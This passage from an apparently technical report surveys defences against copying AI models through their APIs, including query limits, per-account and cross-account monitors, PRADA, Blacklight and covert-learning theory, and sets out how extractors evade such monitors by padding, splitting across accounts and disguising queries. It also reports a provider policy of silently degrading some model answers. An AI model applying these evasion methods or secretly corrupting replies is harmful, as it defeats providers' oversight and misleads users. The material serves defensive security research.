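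A provider can also let the model reason normally and then have it rewrite the reasoning before the customer sees it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, found that simply instructing a model to rewrite the reasoning made it much less useful for training, while the teacher's answers stayed as accurate as before or improved. Allouah and colleagues tested a defence of this type and found that it could noticeably lower the quality of the reasoning itself. Both findings can be true because a correct answer can follow a poor explanation. The defence may therefore be a serious loss for customers who need to check the reasoning, though it matters little to those who want only the answer.

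Ma and colleagues also used the rewriting to plant a watermark that passes into any student model trained on the text, where they could detect it with essentially no false alarms. Like a numbered copy of a model's weights, a watermark helps prove where a copy came from after somebody has made it.

Some companies already alter the data their models handle. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that Anthropic's servers silently inserted descriptions of nonexistent software tools into some requests. A student model trained on those records would presumably learn to rely on those tools.

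Secretly altering answers can make customers distrust a provider. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would silently weaken some answers about AI development. The measure was aimed at research on self-improving AI, not at distillation, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and Anthropic withdrew the policy after widespread anger among researchers. Honest users can try something else if a filter openly refuses their request, but they may act on an answer that was degraded without their knowledge.

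### How much of a rival's progress is copied

Anthropic argues in its February disclosure that the apparently rapid progress of the three laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. The counts of exchanges cannot establish this, because they show only how much the laboratories collected, and a laboratory could have thrown most of it away.

The totals also differ too much to support one conclusion about all three. MiniMax allegedly collected almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek. If an average answer contained 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would yield 300 million tokens, and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would yield 26 billion. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so even 26 billion is a small share. But a few well-chosen examples late in training can affect a model's behaviour more than a much larger number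 of web pages. DeepSeek's smaller collection might have been enough to build a grader or teach a particular skill, but it is much less likely to account for most of what the company's models can do.

A direct test would compare two versions of a laboratory's model, one trained with the extracted data and one without, but only the laboratory could run it. OpenAI's experiment with summaries and full reasoning is the nearest public substitute. It measures how much more one kind of teacher data helps than another, and provides little evidence of how good the student would have been without a teacher.

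The size of the effect matters for policy because the companies use it to argue for new laws. Anthropic's disclosure defends export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. The controls might seem pointless if Chinese laboratories were catching up by their own ingenuity. Anthropic replies that the laboratories made part of their progress by copying and needed advanced chips to copy on a large scale, so the controls restrict copying as well as ordinary training. The argument has some merit, since training a student model on billions of tokens takes a lot of computing. But distillation takes much less computing than building the same abilities from scratch, so it also makes chip controls less effective against a rival.

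OpenAI took its complaint about DeepSeek to Congress in February. In its November document, the company supports tighter chip controls and a law that would let the US government identify and punish foreign organisations that extract abilities from American models. It is reasonable to read these disclosures partly as lobbying, given their timing and content. The Decoder reported the complaints about data theft with open sarcasm, presumably because Google and OpenAI trained their own models on other people's work.

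A company can lobby with accurate evidence, and the technical details in Anthropic's disclosure are specific enough that an independent auditor with access to the logs could confirm or refute them. The companies' interest in the outcome gives more reason to doubt the claims that outsiders cannot measure, especially the claim that rivals could not have advanced so quickly on their own.

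## Monitoring one account at a time

An intruder who made a fake elsewhere needs only one query to check whether a detector will catch it. Searching for a version that passes takes many more queries, and building a substitute model usually takes thousands or more. A provider that counts queries will therefore notice most people who copy a model through a single account, many who search for a fake that passes, and almost nobody who checks a finished fake.

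Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, measured the middle of this range on a classifier that sorted small pictures into ten categories. The classifier was right 92 percent of the time, so someone looking for any mistake could expect to find one after about 13 pictures. Slightly altering a particular picture until the classifier gave a particular wrong answer took an average of 14,720 queries with one standard search method and 325,200 with another. Both methods used only the classifier's answer, without a score to show whether they were getting closer.

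Building a substitute can take fewer queries than such a search if the task is simple. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) copied a classifier that reads handwritten digits. Their substitute scored 83 percent for agreement with the original after 100 queries and 98 percent after 102,400. A classifier for traffic signs was harder to copy. A substitute trained on 430 answers scored 32 percent, and the best score after about 110,000 queries was 62.5 percent. Language models are harder still, and even the smallest of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 involved more than 150,000 exchanges.

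### Query limits

The simplest way to use these numbers is to cap queries. Suppose the provider of a deepfake detector allows each reporter 50 checks a week, two and a half times what the reporter in the earlier example needed. The table shows how long various tasks would take through one account.

| What the intruder wants | Queries | Time at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on one finished fake | 1 | Immediate |
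| Any mistake by a classifier that is 92 percent accurate | About 13 | Less than a week |
| A particular fake that passes, chosen from versions prepared on substitutes | Up to 80 | Two weeks |
| A fake that passes a 99.9 percent accurate detector, by blind trial and error | About 1,000 | 20 weeks |
| A particular wrong answer for a particular picture | 14,720 or 325,200 | More than 5 years, or about 125 |
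| A rough copy of a digit classifier | 100 | Two weeks |
| A close copy of a digit classifier | 102,400 | 39 years |

The figures come from different systems, so they give only a rough idea of the scale. Newer search methods also need fewer queries than those of 2019. Even so, a low cap clearly stops the long searches but not the short ones.

A query limit meant for large commercial customers stops very little. In 2019, Google's image recognition service accepted 1,800 queries a minute from each user, according to Chen and colleagues. At that rate, the 14,720-query search would have taken about eight minutes, and at $1.50 per thousand queries it would have cost about $22. A provider that vets its users knows roughly how many queries they need, so it can set a much lower limit.

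Honest use is uneven, though. A newsroom that checks 20 clips in a normal week might want to check 200 on election night. The provider could let unused allowance build up, say to a maximum of 200, but then anyone who hijacks a rarely used account gets all 200 at once. It could also let an editor ask for a temporary increase, but that works only if someone at the provider is available that night to approve it.

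### When an account stops behaving like its owner

A monitor can compare each account with its own past activity, instead of treating all users alike as a cap does. The provider records how many queries the owner usually sends, at what hours, from which networks and about what kind of material, and investigates when these change. AI providers appear to have published almost nothing about how well this works, but a worked example gives some idea.

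Suppose a reporter checks an average of four clips per working day, with the daily number following a Poisson distribution. She would check 12 or more on about 0.09 percent of days, so a provider that investigates any account reaching 12 in a day would rarely investigate hers. A thief who uses her account to send 80 extra queries in an afternoon is certain to set off this alarm, while one who sends five extra on a single day has an 11 percent chance of doing so. If the thief spreads the 80 over 20 working days, at four a day, the chance of at least one alarm is about 65 percent.

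These odds are good for a monitor that only counts queries, but they depend on the reporter's use being so regular. If she sometimes checks 30 clips in a day, the provider has to set the threshold above 30 to avoid false alarms, and a thief who adds four a day will almost never reach it. Security testers are probably harder to monitor this way than reporters, since they may leave a model idle for weeks and then use it around the clock for a client.

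The method also needs a record of legitimate use for comparison, which a new account lacks. An impostor who opened a fraudulent account has always been its user, so the monitor has no change to detect. If several colleagues have shared an account from the start, their combined habits form its baseline. Comparing an account with its past can catch hijacking, and perhaps the moment when an owner starts to resell access, but it is a poor test of whether the provider should have admitted the user.

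### Why most alarms are false

Hijackings are rare compared with ordinary days of honest use, so even an accurate monitor mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent accounts each day. Over 30 days, this produces about 300 false alarms:

10,000 × 0.001 × 30 = 300

If a thief hijacks one account that month and the monitor catches it, about one alarm in 300 concerns a real hijacking. If the monitor misses the thief, all the alarms are false. In either case, the provider's staff would spend 150 hours a month investigating alarms, at half an hour each. If false alarms fell on accounts at random, 31 percent of honest users would face at least one investigation in a year.

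The same monitor would be much more useful where hijacking is common. With 30 hijacked accounts in the month instead of one, about one alarm in 11 would be real. A provider with a small, carefully protected group of vetted users would therefore see a smaller share of real alarms than one whose customers have just had thousands of login sessions stolen by malware.

Suppose the provider also checks for sign-ins from unfamiliar devices, which occur on 1 percent of honest account-days. If the two signals are independent, only three of the 300 false alarms will also involve an unfamiliar device. If the hijacking sets off both signals, one alarm in four is now real. The second signal is 100 times as likely for a hijacked account as for an innocent one, so it multiplies the odds of a real hijacking by 100, from 1:300 to 1:3.

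The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that the two signals are independent. A reporter who flies abroad to cover an election will check more clips than usual and sign in from an unfamiliar laptop, both because of the trip. If 20 percent of the false alarms about volume happened on such trips, 60 would remain after the second check instead of three, and only one alarm in 61 would be real. A provider learns more from signals that have different innocent causes than from several that a busy week can trigger together.

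*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) combines several measurements to protect malware detectors. Each measurement gives a score between 0 and 1, and a trained model uses the scores to detect whether someone is searching for a file that gets past the detector. Rashid and Such report that this cut the success rate of such searches by more than 80 percent for Android and Windows malware. But all the measurements come from the same stream of queries, so they are less independent of each other than a count of queries and a record of sign-in devices.

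How the provider responds to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. Suspending three hundred accounts a month would anger users and might cut off someone in the middle of an investigation. Asking them to sign in again with a physical security key would take each honest user a few seconds and would stop a thief who had copied only a login session. The result also gives the provider a second signal. This check does not help when the owner is sharing the account willingly.

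False-alarm rates can also exceed their target when ordinary traffic changes. Khilar tested a per-account monitor on real chat records, aiming for false alarms in 1 percent of weeks, but they occurred in 5.3 percent. If the rate in the worked example rose by the same factor, the provider would have to handle about 1,600 false alarms a month.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

Juuti and colleagues built PRADA, a monitor meant to recognise copying from how a client's queries relate to one another, without relying on how many there are. It became a standard baseline for later work.

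When a client submits an image, PRADA records the class the model assigns to it and measures its distance to the nearest earlier image from the same client that the model put in that class. For images, this is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. To save memory, PRADA compares new images with only a selection of the old ones, chosen to be some distance apart.

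Once it has more than 100 of these distances, PRADA discards extreme values and checks whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It uses the Shapiro–Wilk test, which calculates

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, x̄ is their average, and aᵢ are fixed constants based on where sorted values from a bell curve are expected to fall. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve and lower when they do not. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold the provider chooses.

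The method assumes that the distances between queries follow a bell curve unless the customer is copying the model. Mathematicians had shown that distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow such a curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected honest customers' images to behave similarly. The copying methods of the time altered a few real images in fixed-size steps to make many more. The same few distances therefore recurred, producing spikes instead of a smooth curve.

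"PRADA: Protecting Against DNN Model Stealing Attacks" tested the detector on the digit and traffic-sign classifiers against four copying methods, two of them new and two from earlier research. For comparison, it also simulated 30 honest clients who each submitted 6,000 images. On digits, PRADA raised no false alarms and caught every method tested. It caught two of them after 120 to 140 queries and another, which began with a long series of random images, after 5,560.

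PRADA did worse on traffic signs. At a threshold that gave no false alarms, it missed one of the four methods, because that method's larger steps produced distances like those between ordinary photographs. A stricter threshold caught all four, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. That rate excludes the realistic case of a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, which set off many false alarms at the stricter threshold. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable everywhere. A fact-checker who submits successive frames of one video to a deepfake detector might cause the same problem.

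The absence of false alarms among 30 simulated clients is also limited evidence that false alarms would be rare. Even if the monitor wrongly flagged nearly 10 percent of honest clients, a test of 30 would produce no false alarms about one time in 20. The simulated clients also drew their images at random from a few research collections, which made their queries more orderly than those of real customers.

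Early detection did not always prevent copying either. On digits, PRADA caught two of the methods soon after they switched from real images to altered ones, but by then the copier had the answers to 100 real images, enough to train the substitute with 83 percent agreement. On traffic signs, the copier's substitute had only 32 percent agreement at the same stage, so the alarm came in time to protect most of the model's value.

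An extractor who knew exactly how the test worked could hide by adding filler queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take four to eleven times as many queries in total. PRADA therefore works better alongside a cap on queries, because the filler counts toward the cap. But PRADA examines each client separately, so an extractor can avoid it by splitting the queries across enough accounts.

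Juuti and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by blocking the client or returning wrong answers, such as the model's second or third choice, to spoil the substitute model. Wrong answers from a deepfake detector would be dangerous. With hundreds of false alarms for each real one, the provider would mostly be misleading reporters, who might publish a fake because the provider had deliberately labeled it real.

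Copying methods have since moved away from the behaviour PRADA was built to detect. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, found that PRADA responds poorly to copiers who send ordinary images from unrelated collections. In one test, the copier queried a digit classifier with pictures of clothing. Nobody has altered such pictures in fixed steps, so the distances between them can look normal. The assumption that copiers send altered versions of earlier queries also fails for language models, where a copier can send sensible prompts that don't resemble any earlier ones.

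### Looking for near-duplicates

Someone searching for a fake that passes usually submits many versions of the same picture. A monitor can look for these versions, which are a more specific sign than an unusual distribution of distances.

Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network to turn each picture into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar lists even if someone has shifted or brightened one of them. The provider stores the lists for each account. For every new query, the monitor finds the 50 most similar earlier queries and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is too small, the provider assumes that a search is under way and closes the account.

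Both search methods eventually succeeded, but the first set off 288 alarms in 14,720 queries and the second set off 6,377 in 325,200. Each rate is about one alarm every 51 queries. The monitor needs 50 earlier queries for comparison before it can react, so it caught the searches about as early as it could. An attacker would need a new account after each alarm, so forging one picture with the first method would take 288 accounts. Even with the best disguise that Chen and colleagues tried, it would have taken 97.

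How much this protects a system depends on how hard accounts are to get. On a service that anyone can join with an email address, opening 288 accounts is only a nuisance. If a reseller can buy verified identities for $30 each, 288 accounts cost $8,640, compared with about $22 in query fees. If the provider of a restricted detector checks every applicant, few people could get that many accounts at any price.

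Chen and colleagues set the monitor to flag 0.1 percent of harmless queries. Because this rate applies to each query, false alarms add up faster than with the daily rate in the earlier example. If 10,000 reporters each checked 20 items a week and the rate held, the monitor would flag 200 harmless queries every week. The number might be lower, since an account with a short history has fewer pictures to match against. It might be higher, because reporters often have good reasons to check several copies of the same viral image.

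*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses fingerprints in place of the neural network. It takes randomised samples of each picture and calculates a set of one-way hashes from them, which nobody can directly turn back into the picture. Similar pictures share many hashes. Blacklight compares each query with recent queries from all users and refuses to answer when enough hashes match, so an intruder's recent queries still count after they open a new account.

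Blacklight detected most searches after two to six queries, and even the hardest to detect took fewer than 40 on average. It refused the matching queries, which denied attackers the answers they needed, so no search succeeded even when the attacker kept going after the first alarm. The earlier monitor was meant to make attackers use up accounts. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it flagged less than 2 percent of the queries in a search, consistent with the figure of one alarm per 51 queries, and 78 to 100 percent of persistent attackers succeeded.

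Neither monitor can detect a fake that someone prepared on a substitute model and submitted once, a limit Chen and colleagues acknowledge in theirs. Both teams tested their monitor against attackers who knew about it and reported that it held. Other researchers later defeated both monitors with attacks adapted to them.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) explained mathematically why such monitors are hard to repair. A monitor's designer must choose how similar two queries have to be to count as a match. A strict threshold lets an attacker avoid matches by spacing queries further apart, while a loose one causes false alarms by matching different pictures from honest users. They derived upper limits on how many attack queries a monitor can catch at a given false-alarm rate. Better ways of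 measuring similarity improve this trade-off but do not remove it.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), the most recent attempt, presents a new monitor and compares it with Blacklight. An adaptive attack called OARS got past the new monitor, but only by adding so much noise to the pictures that the researchers consider the attack pointless. They argue that any other adaptive attack would have to do the same.

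Heavy noise is an obstacle for a forger who wants a convincing photograph, but less of one if the forger can blame it on an old phone's poor quality. The broader argument also deserves caution, because the designers of earlier monitors also tested them against adaptive attackers, and those monitors failed once other people designed the attacks.

### Karchmer's theorem

Ari Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) examines whether a monitor of this kind could ever be proven to stop extraction. It covers a wide range of monitors that judge clients by the distribution of their queries. A monitor is "complete" if honest clients can use the model freely, and "sound" if it catches extractors before they can reconstruct the model.

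Karchmer proved that no efficient monitor with a basic form of completeness can also be sound for models that a decision tree of moderate size can reproduce. The proof assumes that a problem from cryptography is as hard as cryptographers believe. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of simple questions, such as whether an email contains a link and whether the recipient has written to the sender before. "Moderate" here means that the tree's size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs.

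The problem is called Learning Parity with Noise. Somebody chooses a secret string of zeros and ones, such as 1011. You receive random strings, each with one extra bit, which is 0 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is even and 1 if it is odd. For 1101 there are two such positions, the first and the last, so the bit is 0. With enough correct bits, you can find the secret by routine algebra, but if a random share of the bits are wrong, no efficient method is known for long strings. Karchmer needs a strong version of the assumption that the problem is hard, under which even some very slow methods fail.

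The proof builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which showed how someone can learn from a model while an observer sees every query and answer. The learner disguises each useful query to look random and keeps a secret that makes the answers informative. An efficient program that had seen only random examples of the model's behaviour could write a fake log that no efficient observer could tell from the real one. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025), a follow-up, describes the two aims as efficient learning and covertness.

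A monitor cannot use such a log to distinguish the extractor from a client who sends random queries. It must either accept both, which lets the extractor copy the model, or reject both, which turns away honest customers.

This matters only if some honest customers send queries that look random. They plausibly would if the model's inputs were a list of unrelated yes-or-no features. But honest customers of a deepfake detector are unlikely to send pictures made of random pixels, which look like static, so the provider could safely refuse them. Karchmer extended the disguise to some other distributions, but only those in which each feature varies independently, and only for models that depend on very few of their inputs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend heavily on each other, as do neighbouring words in a sentence. The theorem therefore does not show that anyone can covertly copy a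 modern image detector or language model.

The theorem also does not rule out query limits. An "efficient" extractor here may use any number of queries that grows as a fixed power of the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and a power of three, that is a million queries, which would take about 383 years at 50 a week. The theorem covers only evidence from queries, so a provider can still use payment records, network addresses and identity checks.

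Canetti and Karchmer point out that covert learning is meaningful only when a model is hard to learn from random examples. If a model is easy to learn that way, an extractor can send the same queries as an honest customer and train on the answers. Those queries contain nothing suspicious to detect, so the provider has to rely on limiting the number of queries or reducing what each answer reveals.

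### What stored queries reveal

All of these monitors need some record of past queries, and for some users that record is dangerous. A deepfake detector's log can show which video a reporter is investigating before the story appears, and sometimes who supplied the video. A vulnerability-finding model's log may describe flaws that a company has not yet fixed. A thief could steal these records, an employee could read them, and a court could order the provider to hand them over. A monitor that learns each user's habits also has to record when and where a reporter works.

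Chen and colleagues acknowledge that keeping queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, but their monitor works better the longer it keeps them. An intruder who wanted to avoid every alarm on one account would repeatedly have to wait for old queries to expire. The best disguise the researchers tried set off 97 alarms, so with a storage period of 100 hours, forging one picture would take 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If the provider deleted all queries after one day, it would take about three months.

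The log needs little storage. Each list of 256 numbers takes up 512 bytes, so a reporter who checks 20 items a week adds about 10 kilobytes a week. Storing these lists instead of the pictures also gives users some protection, as do Blacklight's one-way hashes, which hide a picture from someone who has never seen it. But anyone who has the log and the monitoring program can check whether a reporter submitted a particular video by processing a copy of it in the same way, and the person who made the video would already have a copy.

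Shared logs can leak information to people who have no access to them. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, point out that many monitors compare queries from different users to guard against attackers with several accounts. An attacker can submit a chosen input and see whether the monitor refuses it as a near-duplicate. If it does, somebody else has probably submitted something similar.

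Suppose the intelligence official who stole a reporter's password in the earlier hypothetical case fears that a newspaper has obtained a genuine video of a massacre. She has her own copy, which she can submit to the detector through any account she controls. Even without the detector's verdict, a refusal on the first try suggests that someone is already checking the video, and she can start looking for the source.

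The provider could reduce this leak by recording the match silently and acting on it later. That would weaken Blacklight, which stops searches by refusing queries immediately. The provider could also keep a separate history for each account, as Chen and colleagues did, so that one user's queries never affect another's. But then an intruder with several accounts starts with a clean history on each.

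## Monitoring many accounts together

Monitoring each account separately reveals almost nothing when a copier sends two queries from each of a hundred accounts. The provider can instead judge each query by its content, regardless of who sent it, or search across all its accounts for groups that behave alike. Comparing accounts is the more promising method against people who copy language models, but honest customers also behave alike, which limits what a provider can find.

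### Filtering queries by content

Switching accounts does not affect a filter that ignores who sent a query. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter for AI systems that watch energy networks for intruders. A model trained on legitimate inputs estimates how probable each new query is, and the filter blocks any query whose estimate falls below a threshold set on other legitimate inputs.

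A copier who has no suitable data can probe the target with artificial inputs, but these often look nothing like real ones, and the filter exploits that difference. In one demonstration, five real pictures scored between about 8,500 and 16,900 and five artificial ones scored between about −1,500 and −1,350, so a threshold of 5,000 separated them.

For the main test, Schwarzer and colleagues used a classifier of small images, not an energy network. They generated 200 queries with each of two copying methods and sent them first from one client, then spread across 100 identities. The table compares FlowGuard with PRADA, the monitor that tests the distances between one client's queries.

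| Monitor | Copying queries caught from one client | Copying queries caught from 100 identities | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 83 to 84 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| FlowGuard | 96.5 to 100 percent | 96.5 to 100 percent | 17 percent |

PRADA could not detect an attack spread across 100 identities, because two queries from each are far too few for its statistical test. FlowGuard's results stayed the same because the filter never used the identities.

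The 17 percent false-alarm rate is a serious drawback. A reporter who checked 20 items a week would have three or four refused. A lower threshold would reduce false alarms, and for one of the two copying methods it would have barely weakened detection, because nearly every artificial picture scored below nearly every real one. The scores of the other method's pictures overlapped more with those of honest queries.

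FlowGuard also offers little protection against a copier who sends real photographs or sensible questions, because these are as probable as anyone else's queries. Schwarzer and colleagues limit their claim to artificially generated queries. They ran each test once and did not test a copier who made the artificial pictures more realistic. People who distil language models mostly send readable prompts about mathematics or programming, so a provider has to look for evidence in similarities between accounts.

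### Fifty planted accounts

Khilar, an independent researcher, tested whether a provider could tell from queries alone that apparently unrelated accounts were copying its model together. The experiment assumes that the provider has already tried to link the accounts through payment cards, network addresses and device data and found no connection, but still has every query.

The data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat identifies users only by scrambled network addresses, so Khilar treated each address as an account. This is imperfect because people in an office who share one address count as a single account. Khilar designed the monitor using about a million English messages from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks. For the final test, Khilar fixed every setting and ran the monitor once on messages from 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024,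 that had not been used in the design.

WildChat contains no known copying campaigns, so Khilar added simulated ones. In each test week, 50 artificial accounts replaced ordinary ones and sent about 1,640 queries in total, or 33 each. That was typical for an ordinary account, so counting each account's queries would not have exposed them. In the plain version, the accounts sent problems from a public mathematics collection. In disguised versions, they mixed in ordinary users' messages or imitated them.

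The populations were small. Khilar monitored only accounts with at least ten queries in a week, which left 64 to 364 accounts at a time. The planted accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the main test populations. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 copiers would make up 0.05 percent of accounts.

### How the monitor finds a group

The monitor first summarizes the topics of each account's messages. A small language model turns every message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists, and the monitor combines an account's lists into one summary. Messages on the same topic reinforce each other in the summary, while messages on unrelated topics largely cancel out.

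The monitor then compares each summary with what users asked about in the previous four weeks. Some topics are always popular, so asking about them is not suspicious. The monitor subtracts the recent average and adjusts for how much accounts normally differ, which gives a measure of how each account departs from ordinary use. Because the comparison period moves forward every week, gradual changes in people's interests have little effect on this measure.

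The next step is to search for accounts that have shifted in the same direction. Suppose a summary had only two numbers, one for extra interest in algebra and one for extra interest in geometry. An account that sends only copied problems might differ from the average by (8, 6), while one that hides the same problems among ordinary chat might differ by only (4, 3). The ordinary chat halves the size of the shift but doesn't change its direction, so dividing each pair by its length, 10 for the first and 5 for the second, gives (0.8, 0.6) for both.

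Khilar's most robust version of the monitor compares only directions. It also ignores how focused each individual account is, so a single student who asks only about chemistry cannot dominate the search. It finds the strongest shared direction and picks out the accounts that contribute most to it.

Finally, the monitor scores the group and compares the score with a threshold. The score is higher when the group's messages concentrate on a broad topic without repeating nearly the same wording. The monitor detects groups that ask about something ordinary users rarely ask about, whatever the reason. Khilar expected the score to separate copiers, who avoid duplicate queries, from companies whose scripts send one template over and over. But sending four rephrasings of each problem lowered the detection rate only from 88 to 80 percent, so that explanation was mostly wrong.

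The threshold comes from the scores of whole past weeks, and Khilar found that two shortcuts failed. Thresholds set once on early weeks raised alarms in 12 percent of later innocent weeks, against a target of 1 percent. Building artificial innocent weeks from randomly chosen accounts also failed, because it broke up groups of ordinary users who had been active together.

### The benign-coordination barrier

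Hundreds of students with the same homework deadline can ask about the same problems in the same week, and a company may send similar prompts from several accounts. A monitor that searches for the most suspicious group of accounts will therefore find one every week, even when nobody is copying the AI system.

Khilar calls the resulting limit the benign-coordination barrier. For a monitor with a 1 percent false-alarm target, the barrier is the score that the most distinctive innocent group exceeds in only 1 percent of weeks. If that score is 3.2, a campaign that scores 3 will go unnoticed even in a week when no innocent group scores above 1, because the provider had to set the threshold high enough to limit false alarms around homework deadlines.

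The limit is absolute if a genuine group sometimes behaves exactly as the campaign does:

detection rate ≤ α / π

Here α is the false-alarm rate, and π is the share of weeks in which such a group appears. Take 1,000 innocent weeks, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and a class of students who behave exactly like the copiers in 10 percent of weeks. The monitor may raise at most ten false alarms. Even if all ten fall in the 100 weeks when the class is active, the monitor flags the class only 10 percent of the time. A week with the campaign looks the same as a week with the class, so the monitor catches the campaign at most 10 percent of the time too:

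1% / 10% = 10%

If the class appeared in only one week in 1,000, the formula would set no limit. Karchmer's theorem about monitoring clients relies on a cryptographic assumption, while this result requires only that the campaign exactly match a genuine group and that the group appear independently of everything else that week. Real campaigns will rarely match a genuine group exactly, so the closeness of the match matters in practice.

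The strength of the shared direction among innocent accounts changes over time. Khilar measured the strongest such direction and compared it with the same weeks' data after shuffling messages between accounts. In the design weeks it was 1.14 times as strong as in the shuffled data, barely more than chance. In the final 17 weeks it was 2.22 times as strong. A provider therefore has to keep measuring its own customers, because a threshold that works now may fail later.

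### What the monitor caught

The table shows how often three versions of the monitor caught each campaign in the final test.

| Version of the monitor | Plain mathematics problems | Half ordinary messages | Most heavily disguised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the size and direction of shifts | 86 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Compares direction only | 100 percent | 50 to 57 percent | 4 percent | 1.9 percent |
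| Compares direction only and keeps the best of up to 20 groups | 97 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent | 1.9 percent |

The version that compared only directions did better still against the half-disguised campaign in two further tests. It caught 89 percent when a different language model produced the topic summaries, and 96 percent when it monitored everyone active that week instead of a sample. During the design weeks, monitors that examined one account at a time caught at most 1 percent of any campaign.

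The false-alarm rate was nearly twice the 1 percent target, and 17 weeks are too few to measure it precisely. The results also depend on the topic of the copier's prompts. In the design weeks, an early version of the monitor caught 93 percent of campaigns that used mathematics problems, 62 percent of those that used programming problems, and 1 percent of those that used a broad collection of everyday instructions.

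*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a simpler method that does not search for groups. It pools 1,500 queries at a time and compares them with a batch of past queries from honest users. The test adds the average similarity within the new batch to the average similarity within the old one, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two batches. The result is near zero when both batches cover the same mix of subjects. The test caught 59 percent of batches in which 5 percent of the queries came from a copier, and 93.7 percent when the share was 10 percent. It flagged 0.3 percent of honest batches.

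On WildChat, Khilar found that the same test flagged 11.6 percent of innocent weeks. This is probably because Liu and colleagues drew their honest batches at random from the same collections they had used to set the threshold. Real users' interests change from week to week, and a test of all traffic together counts such a change as evidence of copying. False-alarm rates measured on shuffled data are therefore a poor guide to how a monitor will behave in use.

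### How much a hidden campaign learns

A copier who avoids detection by sending mostly useless questions gains little. To measure the gain, Khilar trained a small model on the prompts and answers each campaign would have collected. The model initially solved 3.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on 3,000 plain queries raised its score by 10.4 percentage points, and half-disguised queries raised it by 7.6.

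The most heavily disguised campaign in the table added only 2.2 points. The most successful campaign that escaped every detector added 4.4 points, using problems that an AI model had rewritten to sound as if they came from ordinary users. So the campaigns that escaped kept at most 42 percent of the plain campaign's 10.4-point gain.

That figure comes from a small experiment with 400 test problems, so 4.4 points is about 18 more correct answers. The training answers came from existing collections instead of a live model, and a better writer than the small model Khilar used might have produced more convincing disguises. A different student model that could already do some mathematics gained 9.8 points from only 100 prompts, and disguising them did not reduce that gain. Disguise seems to reduce learning substantially when the copier is teaching a new skill, but not much when the student only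 needs a few examples of how to present its answers.

Detection also comes late because the monitor runs once a week. By the end of the first week, the plain campaign had collected enough to raise the student's score by 8.8 points.

Acting on single weekly alarms also leads to false accusations. At a false-alarm rate of 1.8 percent a week, an innocent population has about a 25 percent chance of triggering at least one alarm in 16 weeks. Khilar also tried a cumulative test that, like the one for detecting smuggled weights, limits the overall chance of any false alarm to 1 percent. The test took three weeks to flag the plain campaign, and by then the student had gained 12.7 points.

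### The square-root law

Khilar also calculated how much a copier could collect without alerting an ideal monitor, one that knows exactly which accounts to watch but sees only their queries. The best disguise is to send the same mix of messages as real users, with slightly more on the useful topic. The number of extra useful queries the copier can send is about

√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

where p is the share of ordinary queries on that topic, n is the total number of queries, and α is the false-alarm rate. In WildChat, 1.48 percent of queries were about the kind of mathematics the copier wanted. A campaign of 1,640 queries a week for 12 weeks sends 19,680. Ordinary use would include about 291 useful queries in that total:

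0.0148 × 19,680 ≈ 291

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, ln(1/α) is 4.605, and the copier can add about 51:

√(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605) ≈ 51

So about 342 of the 19,680 queries would be useful. The number of mathematics questions in ordinary traffic varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 17. An excess of more than 51, three times that, would be hard to explain as luck. This limit grows with the square root of the number of queries, so four times as many queries allow only about twice as many extra mathematics questions.

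Real monitors do much worse than this ideal one. In the most heavily disguised campaign, half the queries, about 820 a week, were on the useful topic, and the campaign still went almost unnoticed. The main difference is that the ideal monitor doesn't have to identify whom to watch.

### Where the monitor fails

Khilar found no usable detector when planted accounts made up 2.5 percent of the population or less. Some versions missed the campaigns and others raised too many false alarms. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February would make up only 2.4 percent of a service with a million accounts, even if all of them were active at once.

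The main difficulty is finding the right group of accounts to score. Khilar built populations of up to 10,000 accounts by pooling data from different weeks. With 50 planted accounts among 10,000, an early version of the monitor detected nothing. When Khilar gave its scoring step the correct list of 50, their score exceeded the threshold every time. The monitor had missed them because groups of innocent users stood out more, so it selected those instead.

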